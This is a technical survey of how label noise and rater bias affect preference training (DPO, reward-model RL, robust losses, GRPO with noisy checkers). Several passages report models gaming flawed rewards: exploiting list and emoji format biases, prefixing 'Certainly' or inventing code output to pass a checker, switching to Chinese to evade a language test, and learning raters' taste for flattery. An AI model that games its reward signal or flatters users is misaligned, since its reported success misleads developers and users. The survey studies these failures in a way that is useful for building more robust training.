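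Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on newly generated answers. Their method, HyPO, needs no reward model or new labels. With Pythia models on the same Reddit summarisation task, it reduced the drift and improved the summaries.

| Model | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.9 | 27.1 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
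| Pythia 2.8B | 69.0 | 49.0 | 44.4% | 50.5% |

HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, which also scores the fresh answers. Those scores help only if they are accurate. Fresh samples can steer a model away from strange answers, but if the reward model favors lists, they also give it more lists to reward. This happened in the repeated DPO rounds of *From Lists to Emojis*, which also found that best-of-N and PPO easily exploited format biases.

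### When one of the networks is too limited

The proof that DPO and reward-model RL reach the same optimum assumes that both networks can represent what they need to learn. A network that cannot do this under any setting of its parameters is *misspecified*. This is a realistic worry. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, paired a 175-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which method does better depending on which networks are misspecified, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

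| Reward model can represent the raters' scores | Language model can represent the ideal policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Reward-model RL, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

When only the language model is too limited, RL still learns the right scores and then finds the best policy the language model can represent. DPO fits the preference labels as closely as it can, which is not the same as maximising the score, and drawing fresh pairs doesn't close this gap. When only the reward model is too limited, RL loses information before it trains the language model, while DPO learns from the labels directly. If both models have exactly the same limits, RL and DPO perform equally well, and DPO with fresh pairs can outperform both.

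A separate reward model also has an advantage when data is limited, because it has to learn only a score for the finished answer. A language model trained with DPO has to turn that score into a preference for each next word, which also depends on how the reference model would continue the text. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-word task in which only k of d features affect the raters' choices. With n labels, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to (k·log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many labels to reach the same error. The faster rate requires an estimator that searches for a small set of relevant features. This search becomes impractical at scale, and a practical version has a weaker guarantee.

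Small experiments with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, agreed with the theory. Freezing half of the language model's layers favoured RL, and weakening the reward model favoured DPO. Other tests used 1,000 to 9,000 labels, and when labels were scarce, ordinary reward-model training learned the preferences better than DPO did.

In all these results, "better" means closer to the scores that produced the labels, whatever those scores are based on. If flattery is one of the ten features that sway raters, a reward model that needs fewer labels to learn raters' preferences also needs fewer to learn their preference for flattery. A reward model that is too small could be even worse, because it may learn an easy feature such as length and miss a difficult one such as factual accuracy.

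## What do the theorems on random label noise guarantee?

Even a network that can represent the correct function will learn the wrong one if enough of its labels are wrong. Most theorems about wrong labels cover random flips, which are the easiest errors to analyse and the least dangerous.

Suppose a share p of careful raters prefers answer A to answer B, and chance then reverses each label with probability ε. A recorded label favours A when a vote for A survives or a vote for B flips, so the recorded share is

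(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Flipping a random fraction ε of the labels multiplies the majority's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, so most labels still favour the same answer as long as ε is below one half. If 80% of careful raters prefer the better answer and 20% of labels flip, 68% of the recorded labels still favour it.

The table shows what each method converges to with unlimited data. Half of the reference model's answers are good, half are poor, and 80% of careful raters prefer a good answer to a poor one.

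| Method and setting | Good answers, clean labels | Good answers, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of chosen answers | 65% | 59% |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 1 | 80% | 68% |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.95% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% |
| Imitation of best-of-4 | 93.75% | 93.75% |

Imitation of raters' choices, DPO and IPO all move less far. Best-of-4 doesn't change, because flips leave the order of the learned scores intact.

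Random label flips also shrink biases. A 60% preference for flattery becomes 56%, and a model trained with DPO at β = 0.1 then flatters 92% of the time instead of 98.3%. But strong preferences shrink slightly more than weak ones. Measured in log-odds, the 80% preference for quality loses 46% of its strength and the 60% preference for flattery loses 41%, so the trade-off between quality and flattery gets slightly worse.

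Random flips do limited harm when there is enough data, but more when there is less. They shrink the lead while the chance variation in a sample stays about the same, so detecting the lead with equal confidence takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Overfitting adds to the harm because most pairs have only one label, and a model that memorises individual pairs will learn the flipped ones backwards.

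### Correcting the loss for flips

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows how to correct DPO's loss if the flip rate is known. Let L(recorded) be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L(reversed) the loss with the label swapped. The corrected loss is a·L(recorded) + b·L(reversed), with a and b chosen so that its average over random flips equals the loss on the true label.

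The true label survives with probability 1 − ε. On average, the combination therefore puts a weight of (1 − ε)a + εb on the true label's loss and εa + (1 − ε)b on the opposite label's loss. Setting these to 1 and 0 and solving for a and b gives

robust DPO loss = [ (1 − ε)·L(recorded) − ε·L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

For example, take ε = 0.2 and a pair on which β times the gap is 2 in favour of the truly better answer. The clean loss is 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.540 if the label is right and 2.794 if it has flipped, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127. The corrected loss is called *unbiased* because its average over random flips equals the clean loss, even though any single value may be far off.

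For a log-linear model with d features and n labels, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

1 / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) · √(d/n)

Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of score differences the model can produce. Flips affect the bound only through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), and squaring that factor gives the extra data requirement above. A bound on the quality of the model's answers also requires the reference model's answers to vary in every relevant feature. The proof assumes a known flip rate, though in practice it would be chosen by cross-validation.

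*Label smoothing*, an older remedy that DPO users know as conservative DPO, differs mainly in one sign:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)·L(recorded) + ε·L(reversed)

The smoothed loss treats each label as slightly uncertain, which on average applies the flip formula a second time. This lowers the 68% in the recorded labels to 60.8%, while robust DPO restores the original 80%.

However, smoothing has an advantage when a model memorises pairs. Ordinary DPO weights each update by w, which fades to zero as the gap widens. Smoothing subtracts ε from that weight, so on a pair with one label it stops widening the gap once the model gives that label a probability of 1 − ε. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third when 20% of labels are flipped, so it keeps widening the gap even when the label is wrong, and its loss has no lower limit. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the parameters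 stay within a fixed range, which is a safer assumption for a small log-linear model than for a large network trained for many epochs.

The correction also works for IPO, SLiC and reward-model training. For IPO, expanding the squares shows that the correction only replaces τ with (1 − 2ε)τ. When 20% of labels are flipped, a τ of 0.1 becomes 0.06. Correcting IPO for random noise is therefore the same as optimising harder, and a developer who tunes τ on clean validation data may already be making this correction.

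Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, found that an unbiased loss isn't necessary. Their alternative puts the flip formula inside the logarithm, so that the model predicts the recorded label instead of the true one:

−log [ ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ( β · gap ) ]

Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss because its average does not equal the loss on clean labels. But Weng and colleagues prove a near-optimal error bound, with the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), for a variant of DPO that adds a further penalty for moving away from the reference model. When 20% of labels are flipped, this loss always lies between 0.22 and 1.61, so a single flipped label can't dominate training as it can under robust DPO.

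### When training stops early

Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They measure how often the trained model ranks a new pair in the wrong order.

One theorem can cover all three losses because every pair has the same weight in the first update. Flipped pairs cancel some of the correct ones, so the average first update is 1 − 2ε times what it would be with clean labels, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. Apart from sampling error, the update's direction stays the same.

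In Im and Li's model, the prompts form two clusters in the network's internal representation, and the correct answer differs between the clusters. Let k measure how tightly each cluster is packed, N the number of labels and d the number of dimensions. If the clusters are far enough apart and the flip rate is no higher than

½ − O( (2 + k)/k · √(log N / N) )

then the error rate is at most a constant times e^(−d·k²/(5(2 + k))). With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential is about 0.02 when k is 0.1 and practically zero when k is 1. More data raises the tolerable flip rate towards 50%. For loosely packed clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(k²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. Near 50% flips, the error rate climbs in an almost straight line to one half, which is random guessing.

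Im and Li also cover noise that depends on the answers, where raters make more mistakes on close calls. The conclusions change little, because raters still pick the better answer more often than the worse one. When they fine-tuned Llama models on short statements about behaviours, accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the behaviour whose two kinds of statement were further apart in the model's representation. An instruction-tuned Llama also separated the statements better than the base model of the same size, and its accuracy held up better when labels were flipped.

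The theorem covers a task in which the model tells two clusters of prompts apart using one-token answers. It doesn't establish how probability shifts between responses when a model writes whole paragraphs, so it doesn't rule out the likelihood displacement described earlier.

### Do flips hurt DPO more than reward-model RL?

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that both methods reduce to logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features when the reward model is linear or the language model is log-linear, so the label noise has the same effect on both.

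They consider two kinds of noise. *Privatised* labels have gone through deliberate random flips at a known rate, so that no single label reveals a person's opinion. Mathematically these are ordinary random flips. *Corrupted* labels come from an adversary who inspects the data and sets up to a share α of the labels at will. If the corruption comes first, the error is of order

√α + 1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

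multiplied by factors that don't depend on the noise. The second term shrinks as n grows, and the first does not. When the corruption comes after the flips, the √α term also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), because the correction that scales up the honest labels scales up the adversary's too.

The error falls as n^(−1/2) when the labels contain only random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues had proved that rate for robust DPO only when the data vary enough in every feature, and n^(−1/4) otherwise. Weng and colleagues later reduced the corruption term from √α to α, using a squared loss and assuming a somewhat weaker adversary. At 1% corruption, the term drops from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants.

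The error bounds for the two methods differ mainly in the data coverage they require. DPO needs broader coverage than reward-model RL (here a cautious form that assumes the worst plausible scores), as in Song and colleagues' analysis without label noise. Random flips multiply both bounds by the same factor, so the theory gives no reason to think that DPO's contrast between answers makes flips more harmful. But these bounds are upper limits on the error, and two methods with the same limit can still perform differently.

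### What about imitation?

None of these works proves a comparable finite-sample bound for imitating chosen answers, but part of the guarantee follows from the flip formula. When the reference model wrote both answers, the answers recorded as chosen are equivalent to a mixture of correctly chosen answers, with share 1 − 2ε, and ordinary answers from the reference model, with share 2ε. With 20% flips, the mixture is 60% to 40%, and 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 50% gives the 59% in the table. With enough data, random flips can therefore only move the imitating model back towards the reference model.

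That protection disappears when other models wrote the answers, since a flip then adds a rejected answer that may be much worse than anything the reference model would write. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the labels train a reward model, so the bounds for reward models apply to that step.

Applying the robust DPO recipe to the imitation loss has a surprising result:

[ −(1 − ε)·log π(y⁺|x) + ε·log π(y⁻|x) ] / (1 − 2ε)

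An unbiased correction for label flips adds a term that lowers the probability of the rejected answer, which turns imitation into a contrastive objective. This objective has no lower limit, because the rejected answer's log-probability can keep falling. Plain imitation avoids this danger but yields a smaller improvement.

### Reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker

In mathematics and programming, a *checker*, such as a set of unit tests, can replace the reward model. It scores each answer 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), sometimes wrongly. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that the difference, J = TPR − FPR, determines whether training helps.

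They study GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In the simplest version of their analysis, if b is the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the checker's scores, then

rate of change of b = −η · (J/s) · b²(1 − b)²

Every factor other than J is positive, so wrong answers die out when J is above zero, take over when it is below zero, and show no systematic change when it is zero. A checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so training on it still works. If both kinds of error occur at rate ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for preference labels.

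Above zero, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the final result. The slowdown grows as wrong answers become rarer. By this equation, training with a checker that errs 20% of the time in each direction takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker to cut wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and about 4.5 times as long to cut them from 10% to 1%.

Experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B on Python programming showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0, but the rule isn't exact in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a Llama-3.1-8B model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The survey also reports that false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

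### Why more data doesn't remove a shared bias

The sign rule treats TPR and FPR as averages that the model can't influence. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when the model can influence them. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound working, while the one trained with "python" wrote code-like text and made up the output.

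The error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. As the model learns to use the word, the false-positive rate climbs towards 1, and J falls to zero or below. The error rate can also fall during training. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. This only delayed learning, because the models found ways to get past the language test, as Qwen did by switching to Chinese. Random errors have no such pattern for a model to exploit or avoid.

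Preference labels have the same weakness. In the flattery example, random flips would leave the true 50% at 50%, so no flip rate can explain the raters' 60% lean. The raters' bias has changed the preference that training estimates. With 100 labels, the estimate is 60% give or take about 10 points, so the lean might be due to chance. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about 1 point, and the labels give strong evidence for a preference the model shouldn't have.

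*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected shortfall in quality into a fixed term, which arises when the assumed preference model is wrong, and terms that shrink with more data. If the true score measures only quality, raters' taste for flattery makes the preference model wrong and adds to the fixed term. The paper's method reduces the variance of the estimates but leaves the fixed term unchanged.

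The corruption theorems come closest to covering a shared bias. If raters choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the effect is the same as replacing 20% of honest labels with votes for the flattering answer, so α would be 0.2. The theorems then limit the error to an amount that grows with α, but they allow that error to be permanent.

Correcting for random flips can make a bias stronger. If the 60% comes entirely from the raters' taste and a developer assumes that 20% of labels have flipped, robust DPO estimates the true preference as (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67%. With β at 0.1, flattery then rises from 98.3% to 99.9%.

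## Which methods lose most when labels are flipped at random?

In most experiments on random flips, researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of a preference dataset's pairs, train on the result, and test on unaltered pairs. Plain DPO usually loses more performance than the other methods tested, but the gap depends on the dataset, the number of passes over it and the metric.

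Two measures are common. *Preference accuracy* is the share of test pairs with unflipped labels in which the trained model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. *Win rate* is how often a judge, usually another AI model, prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed alternative. These measures, of ranking and writing respectively, sometimes give conflicting results.

The added flips also come on top of errors already in the data. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random leaves 35% wrong. A "0%" column therefore doesn't show how a method would do with perfect labels.

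### The 2024 experiments

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and answer chat requests. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, so they knew exactly how many they had corrupted. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in that share lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it did worse than the starting model.

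The earlier formula for DPO gives a curve of the same shape. If all labels are correct before flipping and β is 0.5, as in this experiment, the share of good answers in the two-answer example is 94% when 20% of labels are flipped, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Later papers quote the 30-point drop as a general warning, but it applies only to the steep end of the curve.

The experiments also included raters who err more often on close calls, and a reward model with random errors in its scores. At the same overall error rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same damage. Raising β generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. This fits the theory, because flips already reduce how far the model moves and a larger β reduces it further.

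In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared several losses on Pythia-2.8B, using a large set of Anthropic dialogues. Their own method, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs whose labels the model assigns low probability. The table shows preference accuracy.

| Method | Original labels | 40% flips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 8.4 points |
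| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 7.3 points |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 7.4 points |

Most of Dr. DPO's lead at 40% flips was already present with the original labels. Its lead was larger in the answers it wrote. With 40% flips, GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO. The two models had moved about equally far from the reference model, with KL divergences of 8.0 and 8.3, so distance doesn't explain Dr. DPO's higher win rate. But its win rate with the original labels was only 56.7%, and it is hard to see why wrong labels would improve it, so gaps of around five points in this measure may mean little.

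IPO's accuracy was on average 3.8% higher than DPO's in relative terms, but IPO did worse than DPO on a separate set of chat questions after training with 40% of the labels flipped.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made that year's widest comparison in *ROPO*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets, two of chat answers and one of Reddit summaries, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Their method, ROPO, limits the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts and repeatedly filters out the pairs with the highest loss. The table shows how much win rates fell compared with no added flips, across the six combinations of model and dataset.

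| Method | Average loss, 20% flips | Largest loss, 20% flips | Average loss, 40% flips | Largest loss, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 | 21.6 |
| IPO | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| Label smoothing | 4.0 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 17.4 |
| Robust DPO | 2.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| ROPO | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

IPO's advantage over DPO isn't dependable. IPO looks much more robust when 20% of labels are flipped, but at 40% it lost more than DPO in three of the six combinations. These methods are all contrastive, yet they differ greatly in how much they lose, so it is hard to blame contrast itself for sensitivity to flips.

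On the Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate of Mistral trained with DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass over the data to 48.6% after three. We'd expect this if the model first learned the general pattern and then memorised individual wrong labels.

### When flips depend on the answers

Real labeling mistakes probably cluster in certain kinds of pairs. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) imitated this with a small model that scored each pair on features such as the answers' average length, their difference in length and how predictable the text was. They then reversed the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold.

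Some kinds of pair therefore ended up with nearly all their labels wrong, while others kept their original labels, so averaging over similar pairs can't correct the errors. The flips still aren't a systematic bias in the sense used so far, because the features don't depend on which answer the rater chose. As a result, the flips don't consistently favour longer answers or any other kind.

The comparison included SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, scores answers by average log-probability per token, and requires a minimum gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. The table shows results for Pythia-1B on two datasets. The chosen and rejected answers differ much more clearly in the second, HH_Golden.

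| Method | Accuracy on UltraFeedback, 0% → 40% flips | Win rate on HH_Golden, 0% → 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% → 51.9% | 87.0% → 26.9% |
| SimPO | 63.6% → 51.8% | 65.1% → 27.5% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% → 53.9% | 88.4% → 49.1% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% → 47.7% | 77.3% → 54.1% |
| ROPO | 70.8% → 54.1% | 70.5% → 49.2% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% → 70.8% | 88.7% → 78.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO and SimPO are the most sensitive to randomly flipped labels. The win rates on HH_Golden support this conclusion, but on UltraFeedback, robust DPO lost the most accuracy and ended up below chance.

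The reason may be that robust DPO assumes the same flip rate everywhere. At an assumed rate of 40%, its correction adds 2 to the weight of every pair, while the weight in ordinary DPO never exceeds 1. Robust DPO would push much harder than ordinary DPO towards the recorded labels, even in groups where most of them are wrong.

The ranking was also inconsistent across the bigger models. When Xu and colleagues raised the flip rate from 20% to 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, SimPO's win rate fell from 63% to 39% and DPO's from 63% to 56%. On Mistral-7B, both methods lost about 10 points.

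FA-DPO, the method the paper proposes, learns which pairs are likely to have flipped labels and adjusts the loss for each one. It barely lost any accuracy, but the test favored it because the artificial flips came from the same type of model that FA-DPO fits, and both used length as an input. A developer who doesn't know what drives raters' mistakes should expect it to lose more accuracy.

### How far robust losses now close the gap

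The most recent results for purely random flips are better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 when the model's preference matches the label. It falls as the model's preference contradicts the label more strongly, and at 0 the method treats the label as reversed.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with three random seeds per flip rate. A reward model compared the answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means equally good. Robust DPO and label smoothing had an advantage because they were given the true flip rate.

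| Method | 0% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | n/a | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | n/a | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Two 2026 methods, Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, lost nothing as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%, while DPO lost more than 15 points. PLC-DPO mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, in proportions that depend on the model's confidence. On this evidence, developers can remove most of DPO's weakness to random flips while still training on the contrast between answers.

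It is less clear why RW-DPO and PLC-DPO work. Both beat DPO even without added flips. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet its win rates were as good as RW-DPO's, so finding the wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Applying the same correction to every pair isn't enough either, since label smoothing does that and did worse than plain DPO.

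Having only one label per pair also limits how reliably any method can identify flipped labels. If 80% of careful raters prefer answer A, a vote for B may be a flip or an honest minority view. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the raters' true scores would misjudge such a label 20% of the time if flipped and correct labels were equally likely to begin with.

Their simulations separate two kinds of error that win rates combine. In a model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features, training can get the overall strength of the preferences wrong, or it can get their direction (the balance between features) wrong. The table averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%, and its second kind of flip is tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference.

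| Method | Total error, random flips | Direction error, random flips | Direction error, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.566 |
| Training on correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.153 |

RW-DPO cut the total error by 40% but hardly changed the direction, so nearly all the improvement came from restoring the strength of the preferences, which a developer can also change by adjusting β. Direction matters more for rater bias because it determines how much flattery a model learns for a given gain in quality. When flips followed a feature, RW-DPO and every other robust method in the comparison left most of that error in place.

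### Does an imitation term help?

Two studies come close to testing imitation under label flips, because they add an imitation loss to a contrastive one. *Triple Preference Optimization* (TPO; Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses three answers per prompt. It contrasts a chosen answer with a rejected one, without a reference model, and imitates a third, "gold" answer that the judge rated highest.

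Saeidi and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on 40,000 UltraFeedback prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in half of the pairs, then in all of them. With every pair swapped, DPO's scores fell to zero on grade-school maths problems and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests. TPO's scores also fell, but to a level the researchers call acceptable.

This test is narrow because the gold answers stayed clean throughout, so it doesn't show what happens when a model imitates mislabelled answers. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contain no information about quality, and with all of them swapped, the worse answer is consistently labelled as better. A method that ignored the pairs and copied the gold answers would have done well. The DPO model had already trained on the same gold answers before it saw any pairs, but that wasn't enough to protect it. The result supports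 continuing to imitate trusted answers during preference training.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) is a fairer test of that, because its imitation term copies the chosen answer, which is the worse one when a label is flipped. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) tested CPO on robot control. A robot arm had learned to reach a finish line by going around obstacles on the left or right, and the preference labels favoured the left-hand route.

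| Method | Reached the line, at 0% / 20% / 30% flips | Took the left-hand route, at 0% / 20% / 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 76% / 77% / 78% | 69% / 70% / 71% |
| IPO | 65% / 49% / 69% | 63% / 47% / 58% |
| SimPO | 43% / 10% / 27% | 43% / 9% / 21% |
| RoDiF | 88% / 86% / 84% | 88% / 86% / 84% |

Before preference training, the arm reached the line 78% of the time and went left about 20% of the time. Compared with that baseline, CPO learned a good part of the preference and kept its success rate, even with 30% of labels flipped. RoDiF, which tolerates a set share of contradicted labels, did even better without an imitation term.

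Comparing CPO with SimPO doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. Neither uses a reference model and only CPO imitates, but they also differ in other ways, such as SimPO's minimum gap, and SimPO was already much worse without any flips. IPO and SimPO both did better at 30% flips than at 20%, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large. CPO also didn't behave like a pure imitator, since it took the left-hand route about 70% of the time at every flip rate. Every chosen run in the clean data went left, so a pure imitator would have gone left 100% of the time without flips and 70% of the time with 30% flips.

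None of these flip experiments included a model trained only on chosen or top-scored answers. ROPO has a step that Liang and colleagues call rejection sampling, but that step uses the new answers as rejected examples in further contrastive pairs. The experiments also omit KTO trained on flipped labels and PPO with a reward model trained on flipped labels.

The prediction that label flips weaken imitation of raters' choices but barely affect imitation of best-of-N answers still rests on theory. The noisy-label experiment by Aouad and colleagues only partly supports the best-of-N claim, because nobody then trained a language model on the selected answers.

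### Reinforcement learning with a noisy checker

When a checker scores the answers, researchers can flip its results directly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) did this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* while training Qwen3 8B with GRPO to write short Python programs, each of which had to pass three unit tests. They flipped 10% of the results in four ways and measured the final score with the correct tests.

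| What flips together | Final score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (correct tests) | 88.4 |
| All results for a whole group of answers | 88.3 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 88.1 |
| All results for one answer | 86.3 |
| Each result separately | 85.2 |

Flipping all the labels in a group with probability ε reverses every comparison GRPO makes within that group, so the average update before clipping is 1 − 2ε times the clean one. Flipping the labels of single answers scrambles the ranking within the group, so the average update is no longer simply the clean one scaled by 1 − 2ε.

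With whole-group flips, the late scores stayed within one point of the clean result up to a flip rate of 20%, fell by two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 test problems. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

A whole-group flip is the closest equivalent of a flipped preference label, because both reverse a complete comparison. However, Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem appeared, so a wrong verdict in one pass could be right in the next. A fixed preference dataset repeats the same wrong labels in every pass. This may partly explain why 20% flips hurt RL so little while DPO got worse with more passes. Because the noise enters training differently, these results don't show that RL handles a given set of wrong labels better.

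Results from other checker experiments vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of maths problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were flipped, and 75.9% without flips. In another study, independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that drop may come from the training setup, which left out GRPO's usual clipping.

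Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The final score was 86.9 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the scores given by the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one also approved more failing ones. Each judge was used in only one run, so the experiment doesn't show which mistakes caused the decline.

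## What happens when a systematic bias is planted in the training data?

Researchers can test more directly whether contrastive objectives amplify a systematic bias by planting one in the training data. Experiments that flip labels at random can't show this, because random flips don't favour any kind of answer. In the direct test, researchers give the chosen answers a harmless feature, such as a particular word, then train a model and count how often it uses that feature. DPO should learn the feature because, as *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains, anything that predicts the winning answer helps to lower the loss. In *BA-DPO* (2026), the planted feature was the name signed under an answer, and DPO learned it in every setting. It is harder to find out whether imitating top-rated outputs picks up less of the bias.

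### Imitation, DPO and KTO on the same planted patterns

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using imitation of the chosen answers, DPO and KTO at each size. Their nine datasets covered questions about a document, school arithmetic, and writing tasks with constraints such as a word limit. Each dataset had two versions, one with the planted pattern in 10% of the pairs and one with it in 90%, for a total of 162 trained models.

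Some patterns were surface cues. In one document dataset, for example, the affected chosen answers contained a date unrelated to correctness, and the rejected answers contained no date. Other patterns narrowed the range of chosen answers, for instance to numbers from 1 to 5. The table shows average accuracy on a wider range of test questions, first with the pattern in 10% of pairs and then in 90%.

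| Task and planted pattern | Imitation | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: a set word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 only | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: a set word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: answer never early in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
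| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Writing: three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |
| Writing: word limit and fixed sentence ending | 0% → 0% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Writing: banned word and fixed sentence ending | 0% → 0% | 11.9% → 13.3% | 0.2% → 0.6% |

Imitation did better on most of the document tasks, while the contrastive methods did better on arithmetic by more than 10 points throughout. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that copying a whole answer helps the model use the document, while preference methods may overemphasise any token associated with correct answers. But the gaps were already present when only 10% of pairs had the planted pattern, so the pattern probably explains little of them.

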